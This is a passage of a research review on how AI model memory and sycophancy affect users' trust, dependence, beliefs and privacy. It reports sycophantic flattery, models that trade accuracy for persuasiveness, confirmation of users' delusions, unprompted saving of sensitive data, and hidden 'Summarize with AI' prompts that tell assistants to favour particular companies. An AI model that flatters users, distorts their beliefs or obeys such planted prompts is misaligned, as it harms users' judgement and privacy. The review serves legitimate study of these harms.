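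The researchers then classified each participant by whether liking and wanting rose or fell over the month. Wanting rose while liking fell for 23% of participants, which the researchers call a signal of dependency formation. The proportion was about 4 percentage points higher among people with relationship-seeking models. Among those who also discussed emotional topics, it was 9 points higher than among people who debated policy with a relationship-avoiding model. The classification uses only the direction of each trend, so somebody whose ratings barely moved could count as forming a dependency. It is therefore better evidence of a difference between the groups than of how many people became dependent.

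The topic of conversation also affected reliance. People who discussed their emotions relied on the AI 8.6 points more than those who debated policy, and the difference grew over the month. The AI's relationship-seeking behaviour raised reliance by only 2.7 points. Someone who confides in a rather formal assistant may therefore come to rely on it more than someone who discusses tax policy with a friendly assistant.

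Recommenders can have the same mismatch between immediate and later reactions. Raters who compare two answers in a single sitting judge friendly behaviour when its appeal is highest. Kirk and colleagues warn that developers who train on such ratings will overestimate how much people enjoy that behaviour a month later. Relationship-seeking models also did worse on a test of sycophancy that the researchers ran before the trial, where scores rose from 37% at the least relationship-seeking setting to 89% at the most. Some of the effects attributed to friendliness in the trial may therefore be due to flattery.

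### Feeling remembered

Smaller studies also suggest that people notice and value memory. In *M2HRI* (2026), about 15 people compared robots with and without long-term memory. They found the robots with memory more natural to talk to (d = 0.80) and far more aware of their preferences (d = 3.27), though the second result mainly confirms that the memory worked.

*Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points* (2026) followed people through repeated sessions with the conversational agent InteLLA. When people felt well remembered, they tended to disclose more in the next session, which resembles the faster growth in disclosures that Akbulut and colleagues detected. Deeper disclosure was also associated with greater enjoyment. But feeling remembered depended partly on how familiar and enjoyable earlier conversations had been. Someone who is enjoying the conversation may be more willing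 to forgive a memory lapse, so the link between feeling remembered and disclosing more doesn't show that better memory would increase disclosure.

*From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) tracked people for 14 days as they used PAIR, a companion that remembered earlier sessions, and found that they used it about as often at the end as at the beginning. Their messages got about 4% shorter each day, a drop of more than 40% by the last day, while their ratings of its helpfulness rose slightly. People seem to have learned to get what they wanted with less typing, which an engagement metric based on message length would have counted as a decline.

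### Flattery without memory

Flattery can change people's judgement in one sitting. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with a total of 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being a person in a quarrel and read a reply that either supported or criticised that person's behaviour. They did not know that Reddit users had judged the person to be in the wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI for eight turns, and the AI either affirmed or disapproved of what they had done.

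After the live chats, people with the affirming AI were more convinced they had been right, by about 1 point on a 7-point scale. They were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the AI more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. When writing to the other person in the dispute, 75% of people who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received support.

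Changing the tone made no difference to these judgements. Nor did telling people whether the reply came from an AI or a human, although they trusted it less when they thought it came from an AI. Cheng and colleagues conclude that almost anyone can be susceptible, and argue that developers have little reason to remove behaviour that users prefer.

The experiments had no neutral version, because readers often took neutral replies as approval, so they could not show how much of the difference came from the flattery and how much from the criticism. If Ruth quarrels with a friend, an AI that takes her side may harden her position, or one that criticises her may soften it. Either effect would produce the gap that Cheng and colleagues measured.

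*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) dealt with this by adding a neutral AI that offered several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. Its longest experiment randomly assigned 1,364 people to four groups. Three groups had 12 conversations over three weeks with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, and the fourth had no conversations. Participants chose from 16 topics, each about something unwise they might be about to do, such as refusing to help someone or neglecting their sleep. The software deleted the chat history after every session.

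Even when the AI had no memory, people in the sycophantic and neutral groups felt better understood by it as the weeks passed. The sycophantic group started higher and rose faster. Its members were also less satisfied with their real-world social interactions, averaging 5.51 on a 7-point scale against 5.70 in the neutral group (d = 0.20), but they did not spend less time with other people. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that feeling understood so easily by an AI made ordinary company seem worse by comparison. The supporting analysis is correlational, because the researchers assigned the AI's behaviour but not how understood people felt.

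People still said they would rather go to friends and family than the AI for personal advice, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a 7-point scale in the sycophantic group than in the neutral one. The difference appeared early and persisted, whereas a strong feedback loop would have widened it week by week. The sycophantic AI mainly affected relationships. Compared with the neutral AI, it did not make people more certain of their views or less intellectually humble.

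The effects were no larger for people with weaker social ties, more agreeable personalities or more trust in AI advice. This counts against one version of the vulnerable-user prediction, but the groups do not include people in a mental health crisis, who might react quite differently.

In a separate experiment, 500 people tried the three kinds of AI, without labels, and chose one to continue with; 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. They were more likely to say that it understood them best, but not that its advice was the most useful. Users who can choose an assistant's personality may therefore choose a flattering one, and a company that keeps the version people prefer would make the same choice for them.

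### Personal information and political persuasion

The belief-shift prediction has been tested less in trials lasting weeks, but there is a great deal of evidence on single conversations. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, in which 19 language models tried to move people towards a set position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers measured persuasion by comparing the final ratings with those of people who had not had a persuasive conversation.

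Some of the models had personal information about participants. In the simplest version, the model's instructions included the participant's initial opinion and their reasons for it. In others, the researchers trained models on people's opinions and nine further facts about them, such as age and party, or used that information to select the most persuasive replies. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than 1 point. A model told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points in total.

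| Change to the model | Added persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Personal information, averaged over all methods | 0.43 |
| Ten times the computing power in training | 1.59 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Choosing the replies predicted to change opinions most (open models) | 2.32 |

The researchers trained a reward model on how earlier conversations had changed people's opinions. At each turn, the software generated at least 12 possible replies and picked the one predicted to be most persuasive. Because the reward depends directly on changing the user's mind, this method resembles the incentive to shift preferences more closely than any form of memory does. The instruction to use facts worked because people found conversations with many claims convincing. But the changes that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

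Akbulut and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Matz and colleagues with results more favourable to personalisation. Messages matched to people's personalities or politics were more influential than generic ones. However, Matz and colleagues tailored written messages, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues tested live conversations. In a conversation, any model can respond to the reasons a person gives, which leaves less for stored information to add.

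A month after people talked with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect on their beliefs remained. Persuasion can also correct mistakes. In a 2024 study by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, conversations with an AI durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories.

But the belief-shift prediction is about an assistant that adapts to the user's views and gradually reinforces them. A sycophantic model is closer to this than a model that argues for a position chosen in advance. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Rathje and colleagues in which a single conversation with a sycophantic model made people's political views more extreme. This effect resembles the amplification in models of recommenders, but it depends on the assistant agreeing with what the user has just said, which doesn't require memory.

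Kirk and colleagues may have the most relevant data. Their participants, half of whom used a model with memory, discussed moral dilemmas and possible donations to charity each week so that the researchers could measure changes in belief and behaviour. The researchers reserved those results for a separate paper. Their published results on memory cover what participants thought of AI, but not whether four weeks of personalised conversation changed their opinions on other subjects.

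### Repeated use

Akbulut and colleagues attribute the increases in closeness, perceived usefulness and perceived competence in all their groups to repeated exposure. This is plausible because the ratings rose whether or not the model had any personal information. But everyone had the same number of sessions, so the trial did not vary exposure. The set topics also moved from describing an ideal relationship to planning a difficult conversation with a real person. If participants discussed them in that order, later conversations might have felt more intimate even if they had talked to a different AI each day.

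The effect of exposure varied in other trials. People felt increasingly understood over three weeks in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, but less understood over four weeks in Kirk and colleagues'. The trials used different models and questions, so it is difficult to say why the results differed. Kirk and colleagues also compared their main participants with 1,506 people who had only one session. The odds of saying goodbye to the AI were twice as high after a month of conversations, but the researchers had not randomly assigned people to one study or the other.

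The effect of practice on people's reliance on an assistant may depend on whether they learn how good its advice was. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) tested this with assistants that gave helpful, mixed or unhelpful advice. When people received feedback after each conversation, their reliance on good and bad assistants gradually diverged. A second experiment recruited 144 psychology students and gave them no feedback. Their reliance on each kind of assistant stayed about the same, so repeated use alone did not make them more dependent or better at detecting bad advice.

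The trial closest to ordinary use is Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, which followed 981 people for four weeks. The researchers randomly varied the mode and type of conversation but let participants decide how much to use the chatbot. They found no overall effect of either mode or type. But people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse psychosocial outcomes, as did people who trusted it more or felt more socially attracted to it.

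Heavy use may be harmful, but people who were becoming lonelier for another reason might also have chosen to use the chatbot more. To isolate the effect of use, researchers would have to assign people to use the same assistant often or seldom, and check that those told to use it seldom didn't turn to another one.

### Memory, disposition and exposure

To separate these three possible causes of harm, researchers must vary each of them independently of the other two. The main trials compare as follows:

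| Trial | Memory | Disposition | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akbulut and colleagues | Randomised: past chats, questionnaire or neither | Not varied on purpose, but instructions differed | Five sessions for everyone |
| Kirk and colleagues | Randomised: on or off | Randomised: five levels of relationship-seeking | Four weeks, compared with a separate one-session study |
| Cheng and colleagues | None | Randomised: affirming or disapproving | One reply or conversation |
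| Ibrahim and colleagues, longest experiment | Deleted after each session | Randomised: sycophantic, neutral or challenging | 12 sessions, or none |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Personal details, but no past chats | Randomised: persuasion strategies and training | One conversation |
| Fang and colleagues | Not varied | Mode and type of conversation randomised | Chosen by the participants |

The evidence is strongest for the effects of a model's disposition. Independent teams changed how a model behaved and found effects on trust, attachment, willingness to apologise and satisfaction with other people. Most of these effects occurred without memory. Memory had small effects on how people regarded the AI and possibly on how much they told it. The evidence on exposure is weakest because researchers seldom assigned it at random.

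The trials tested only part of the dependence prediction. Memory did not measurably increase closeness in five days, though it made the AI seem slightly more like a friend over four weeks. It did not increase acceptance of bad suggestions. We still don't know whether memory makes people use an assistant more, because both memory trials set a fixed schedule and paid people to follow it. Neither tested lock-in, because participants had not built up anything they would lose by switching to a rival.

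### What the designs miss

Four weeks is short compared with the years for which people may keep an assistant. Longer studies have had mixed results. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a 12-month study of adults in four English-speaking countries. Lonely people were more likely to seek companionship from chatbots, and those who did tended to become lonelier. *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2025) describes a study of severely lonely college students in China who used the companion app Replika. Their loneliness fell more over five months than that of students who relied on standard psychological support. Neither study isolated the effect of memory, and the kind of help people would otherwise have received may explain much of the difference in results.

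The researchers also chose what participants would talk about, or gave them a list of topics. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that people who choose their own topics might behave differently. Ruth may ask her assistant about shoes on Monday and a quarrel on Tuesday, and it might mention her running in both answers. A trial in which every conversation is about relationships can't detect that kind of leakage, or show whether memory leads people to talk to the assistant about new parts of their lives.

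Another gap is the effect of inferred traits. Akbulut and colleagues told their model to use what people had said and not to speculate. Commercial assistants may infer traits from photos, searches or patterns in past chats, and tests of models suggest that political mirroring becomes stronger when a model correctly infers the user's politics. People might also object more to a wrong guess about their character than to an accurate reminder of something they said.

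The most important missing test combines memory with sycophancy. Ibrahim and colleagues think that the two could reinforce each other, and so do Akbulut and colleagues. An invented example shows how an average could hide this. Suppose people rate their closeness to four versions of an assistant on a scale from 0 to 100:

| | No memory | Memory | Effect of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral assistant | 40 | 40 | 0 |
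| Sycophantic assistant | 46 | 52 | 6 |

Memory has no effect with the neutral assistant but doubles the effect of sycophancy, from 6 points to 12, so its average effect is only 3 points. A trial that tested memory only with a neutral model would show no effect, and a trial of sycophancy without memory would show half of the combined effect.

Kirk and colleagues came close to this design by crossing memory with relationship-seeking behaviour, which also made their model more sycophantic. Their analysis allowed memory's effect to vary with this behaviour, but their main results give the average across all five settings. With equal groups, the estimated difference between memory's effects at two settings has twice the standard error of its average effect, so a trial needs about four times as many participants to detect a difference as large as that average effect.

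## Records of real assistant use

Chat logs and donated histories record what people chose to ask an assistant and how often, so they can show how common something is outside an experiment. They are weaker evidence of cause, because nobody assigned memory or heavy use at random.

### What ChatGPT saved about its users

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined the memories ChatGPT had saved about real people. EU law lets people request a copy of the data a company holds on them. Eighty regular users, mostly in Europe and the United States, requested theirs and donated their ChatGPT histories. The researchers found 2,050 saved memories, belonging to 65 of the 80 users, and traced each one to the message that had prompted it.

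ChatGPT created 96% of these memories unprompted, which OpenAI's policy allows when a detail might be useful later. The researchers identified users' requests by words such as "remember" and "save", so they would have missed requests phrased differently. But Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, searched in several languages and allowed for misspellings, and still found that 95% of the 7,051 memories in their sample were unprompted. Their sample came from 766 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan.

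In the smaller sample, 28% of memories contained personal data as EU law defines it, such as names or details of a person's finances. About 7% contained data in specially protected categories, most often health, although OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT not to save sensitive information unless asked. These percentages are approximate because GPT-4o assigned the labels and agreed with human annotators only 74% of the time.

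Dash and colleagues also report that 52% of memories contained psychological information. This broad category includes preferences and goals, so a note that a user wants to finish a marathon would count. Nearly three-quarters of the psychological entries recorded a desire, and 14% recorded an emotion.

Zaman and Hoque found health information in 41% of memories, but most of those entries mainly recorded things like age, gender or occupation. The same classifier rated 82% of all memories as posing no privacy risk. Symptoms and stigmatised conditions were the main content of fewer than 4%. The researchers warn that memory can record a passing complaint as a lasting trait, as it would if Ruth's sore calf stayed on file after healing, and their examples show that this happens. But symptoms made up 16% of the health disclosures in chats and only 4% of those in memories, so ChatGPT seems to have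 saved relatively few of them.

Most memories matched what users had said. On average, 84% of the words in a memory appeared in the user's messages or earlier memories, and 47% appeared in the message that prompted it. Word overlap is a crude test, so Dash and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge whether each memory followed from the user's history. It rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as reasonable inferences and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. One user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT noted that the user liked Nirvana.

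A memory can pass both tests and still mislead. The researchers compared memories only with the user's side of the conversation, so they could not detect when a note recorded Ruth's opinion of barefoot shoes but left out the assistant's correction. Bensal and colleagues found that this kind of omission made models repeat users' mistakes.

### A readable profile and a hidden one

ChatGPT's saved memories were sentences that Ruth could open, read and delete, whereas a recommender's scores are hidden. Dash and colleagues link this difference to each system's purpose. A platform that sells advertising can sort people into broad interest groups, but an assistant needs to know a person's plans and goals to continue a conversation with them.

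Readable notes protect only the users who look at them, and most users never asked for the notes. When Zaman and Hoque tried the feature themselves, the message announcing a new memory did not always appear. Tech Times' *ChatGPT Memory Dreaming Update* (2026) explains that deleting a chat doesn't delete the memories drawn from it, so a user has to remove both. According to CJR's *Your Chatbot's Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026), Miranda Bogen found in July 2025 that deleted memories sometimes resurfaced.

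Both audits cover only the older saved notes, which a background process replaced in June 2026. The new system's readable summary may be incomplete, which makes ChatGPT's profile more like a recommender's than it was before.

Outside companies have also begun trying to influence what assistants remember. CJR reports that in February 2026 Microsoft researchers identified more than fifty prompts, from 31 companies, hidden behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. The prompts told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend its products first. The count doesn't show how often these attempts changed anyone's recommendations. Companies that write such prompts resemble creators on a video platform who tailor their work to the ranking system.

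### The lock-in hypothesis

Memory could narrow each user's conversations separately. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop that needs no memory and affects all users together. Suppose many runners tell an assistant that barefoot shoes prevent injuries. The developer trains the next version partly on their chats, and that version becomes more likely to say the same. The runners take its agreement as independent confirmation, although it came partly from them, and they grow more confident. The version after that is trained partly on their more confident chats.

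In the formal model, one assistant and N − 1 users try to estimate an unknown number, such as the effect of barefoot shoes on injury rates. At each step, every user gets a new but imprecise measurement. Users don't talk to each other, but each one combines their own evidence with the assistant's estimate, and the assistant combines everyone's estimates. The more confident an estimate is, the more weight it gets. Confidence changes as follows:

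user's confidence (next) = own evidence + λ₂ × assistant's confidence

assistant's confidence (next) = own evidence + λ₁ × sum of all users' confidence

λ₂ is how far users trust the assistant, and λ₁ is how strongly the assistant learns from each user. A value of 0 means ignoring the other's estimate, and 1 means trusting it as much as one's own.

Each round trip from the users to the assistant and back multiplies the users' confidence by (N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂, where N is the number of users and λ₁ and λ₂ are the trust values. If this product is below 1, the recycled confidence fades and new measurements eventually lead everyone to the truth. If it is above 1, the recycled confidence grows exponentially while real evidence accumulates only at a steady rate, so early errors become permanent. With 100 users, the product exceeds 1 when both trust values are above about 0.1.

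Having hundreds of millions of users may not be enough for an assistant to meet that condition because, as Qiu and colleagues acknowledge, trust in each individual tends to fall as a group grows. If the assistant gives all its users a combined weight of 1, so that (N − 1) × λ₁ = 1, the condition is met only if λ₂ exceeds 1, which means that users trust the assistant more than their own judgement. Fact-checking and knowledge that the model acquires independently of its users also work against lock-in. The theorem shows that the shared estimate will miss the truth, but not by how much.

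The researchers also simulated the loop in words, using GPT-4.1 Nano to play 100 people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum, on topics such as population decline. Another copy of the model played an authority that read all the opinions and announced a combined view. The simulated people then revised their opinions according to how much they were told to trust the authority. On all four topics, the group converged near one end of the scale, even though some statements became more hedged. The simulation shows what the loop can do when people defer to an authority and see no new evidence, but real users can also check claims elsewhere.

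### Convergence and separation

The filter bubble and the lock-in hypothesis both predict that people will encounter less variety, but only the lock-in hypothesis predicts that their views will become more alike. Suppose three runners put the chance that barefoot shoes prevent injuries at 30%, 50% and 70%. A feed that amplifies each runner's view might move them further apart, to 10%, 50% and 90%. A shared assistant that learns from all three might move them all to 65%, and they could all be wrong.

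Qiu and colleagues argue that personalising a model would only replace one large echo chamber with many small ones. Their formula also applies to one user and one assistant. N is then 2 and the condition for lock-in is λ₁ × λ₂ > 1, so at least one of the two must trust the other more than its own evidence. A private loop would therefore need much more deference than a collective one. Memory could help create a private loop if the assistant treated the user's recorded beliefs as evidence.

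### Topic diversity in real chats

Qiu and colleagues looked for signs of lock-in in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations from a website that offered access to OpenAI's models over about a year. They used software to extract the concepts in users' messages and arrange them in a tree, with related concepts on the same branch. They concentrated on the 2.5% of concepts most closely connected with morality, politics or religion. Their main measure of diversity is:

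D = 1 − log(average of T / B) / log(T)

T is the number of concepts in the whole tree. B is the number in the smallest branch that contains two concepts picked at random from the messages. If the two usually have nothing in common, B is close to T and D is close to 1. In a tree of a million concepts, if the smallest branch containing each pair had a thousand concepts, D would be 0.5.

If a feedback loop were making users' ideas converge, the diversity of those ideas should fall over time. On the main measure, diversity fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 Turbo users. The loop should also turn the trend downwards whenever a version trained on newer human data replaces an older one. The trend did turn downwards at all three replacements the researchers could study, although other measures gave less consistent results for one of them.

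The evidence was weaker when the researchers followed individuals. Among the most active 1% of users, new versions were associated with less diversity on all six measures, but only two of the results were statistically significant. A new version may also attract different requests because it is better at some tasks. The analysis used what people typed, which may differ from what they believe. Qiu and colleagues call the results early-stage evidence. The results fit the lock-in hypothesis but are too mixed to establish it.

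### Homogenised writing and political views

People who use the same tool can become more alike even without a feedback loop. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) cites two 2024 studies, one of creative ideas and one of writing, which found that using language models can make people's work more similar. It also cites a 2023 study by Jakesch and colleagues in which writing with an opinionated model shifted the opinions people expressed in their text. The model's own tendencies are enough to explain each result. These studies fit the concern about a single shared model better than the idea of a private bubble.

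People can converge in style or ideas without becoming more politically moderate. A shared assistant could draw its users towards the centre if its answers are balanced, or towards one side if they are slanted. In Qiu and colleagues' simulations, people came to agree more with each other, but on a more extreme position.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in August 2025 that ChatGPT should start from "a fairly center-of-the-road, middle stance" and let users push it a long way left or right, CJR reports. This design may have opposing effects, because the default would give everyone similar answers and the adjustments would make those answers differ. The experiments on conspiracy theories and on sycophantic political conversations also suggest opposing effects. The WildChat study did not measure users' political opinions before and after they used an assistant, so it can't show which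 effect is larger in ordinary use.

### Disempowerment in Claude conversations

The largest study of harm in ordinary use comes from Anthropic. Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They define a person as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. A chat log seldom reveals someone's values, so the study mostly measures the potential for disempowerment.

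A small Claude model first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A larger one then rated each type of potential in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. It also rated four "amplifying factors", including attachment and vulnerability, that might make harm more likely.

| Rating | What counts as severe | Share of all conversations |
|---|---|---|
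| Reality distortion | The assistant confirms a delusion or makes up information | 0.076% |
| Value judgement distortion | The user systematically hands over moral judgement | Between 0.01% and 0.1% |
| Action distortion | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | Between 0.01% and 0.1% |
| Vulnerability | The user is in an acute crisis or severely impaired | About 0.3% |

For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, 0.076% would be 76,000. The researchers also looked for signs that distortion had actually occurred. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, in some cases acting on it by ending a relationship or cancelling a subscription. In 0.018%, they had done something that seemed to conflict with their values, such as sending a message written by Claude and then regretting it. These may be underestimates, because people who regret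 something may not go back and tell the assistant.

The problem was concentrated in personal subjects. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, versus fewer than 1% of those about software development. Reality distortion mostly came from the assistant validating what users already believed. In most of these conversations, the distortion grew as the user built on each confirmation, which is a feedback loop, though one within a single chat.

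Classifier errors matter here because severe cases are so rare. More than 95% of the classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's, but this standard counts "severe" as a match for "moderate". If the classifier wrongly rated one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would account for about two-thirds of a rate of 0.076%. The rates also count conversations, so they do not show how many people were affected.

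### Trends and approval

Sharma and colleagues tracked changes over time in more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose, especially from about June 2025. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards those subjects can't fully explain the rise.

The increase began soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it continued gradually over several months. The new models may have contributed, or users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. As models got better at routine tasks, people may also have had fewer ordinary failures to report, which would raise the share of personal conversations in the ratings. Memory probably did not start the rise, because Claude could not recall earlier conversations until August.

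Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Conversations in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief did too, probably because the users did not recognise it as false. Conversations in which people had acted against their values received a much lower share, since many of those users had expressed regret. Williams and colleagues had to simulate users who rewarded harmful answers, but the ratings from these conversations suggest that real users sometimes reward them too, although nobody knows how they would have rated a better answer.

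A developer need not pass on users' apparent preference for disempowering answers to its models. The researchers wrote 360 prompts that invited such answers and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one up to 32 times. A preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers then selected the best one. Selecting from more answers made little difference to how often the selected answer was disempowering, so the preference model did little to encourage or discourage such answers.

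### Heavy users and attachment

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's main study of emotional use, used automatic classifiers to search conversations for emotional cues. Most users in the sample treated ChatGPT in a fairly neutral or practical way, and a small group of heavy users accounted for many of the emotional conversations. The heaviest tenth of users tended to show more signs of emotional dependence and to feel they had less social contact.

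This pattern matches the vulnerable-user prediction, but it does not show that ChatGPT made these people dependent, because loneliness could explain both the heavy use and the emotional conversations.

The Claude study suggests another way cause and effect could be reversed. Some users who regarded Claude as a romantic partner had written "memory files" containing names, anniversaries and a shared history, to preserve its identity from one session to the next. Their attachment may have led them to create the memory. Usage data could therefore show a strong association between memory and attachment, even though memory had little effect on closeness in the trials. Rich memory might also help some people. Sharma and colleagues suggest that a model that remembers a user's values could be less likely to distort those values.

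### A single case of escalating reliance

*When the Loop Closes* (Cheng and Song, 2026) describes how one of the two researchers built a system and then lost control of it. The system gave a language model a long description of that researcher's values, emotions and attachments. It had separate analytical and emotional modes, and rules meant to keep the emotional material out of the analysis.

Within 48 hours of finishing the system, the participant was handing decisions to the model and using its text to answer other people's criticism. Two observers noticed the change before they knew about the system, and one of them became the co-author. The participant recovered after someone interrupted the conversations and a long, medicated sleep. A second version, which required a new conversation for each mode, caused no similar problem.

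The researchers blame the way language models process their context. A model gives each piece of text a weight proportional to e^s, where s measures its relevance to what the model is working on. Because e^s is never zero, an instruction to ignore the emotional material can't remove its influence completely. By the same reasoning, the only sure way to stop a stored note from affecting an answer is to leave it out of the context. But the note's influence may be tiny. If its s is 10 lower than another passage's, it gets about 1/22,000 of that passage's weight.

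The participant has bipolar disorder and had gone without sleep, so a manic episode could explain some or all of what happened. Cheng and Song say they cannot rule this out, and they do not claim that other people would deteriorate as quickly. The case is evidence that a person can very quickly start to rely on an assistant that has a detailed description of them. It does not show how often this happens, or whether built-in memory, which the system did not use, would have the same effect.

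### What memory does to the news

In April 2026, CJR reported that no study had directly tested how personalisation affects the news and news sources that chatbots present. The closest evidence is from Jain and colleagues, who found that a model's explanations of government policy came closer to students' views when it guessed their politics well. But explaining a policy is different from choosing stories or sources. ChatGPT can use memory to word its web searches, so an assistant might give one user an accurate summary of articles that it would not have found for another.

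CJR describes a study by Nick Hagar of Northwestern University in which all twenty people interviewed preferred AI to going directly to a news publisher, partly because they thought AI was less biased. Twenty interviews can't show how common this view is, but people who hold it may be less likely to check what the assistant left out.

A direct test would ask an assistant the same news questions with a user's own memory, with a stranger's memory and with no memory, then compare the stories, sources and viewpoints in the answers. To learn whether the differences change what people believe, researchers would have to randomly assign users to have memory or not and follow them for months. Qiu and colleagues point out that AI companies are well placed to run such experiments, and that outside researchers could use a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers.

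In June 2026, OpenAI released its new memory system in stages, first to paying users in the United States and then to other countries and free users. These groups differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of memory. Releasing it in random order within each group would have allowed a fair comparison between people who had the new memory and people still waiting for it.
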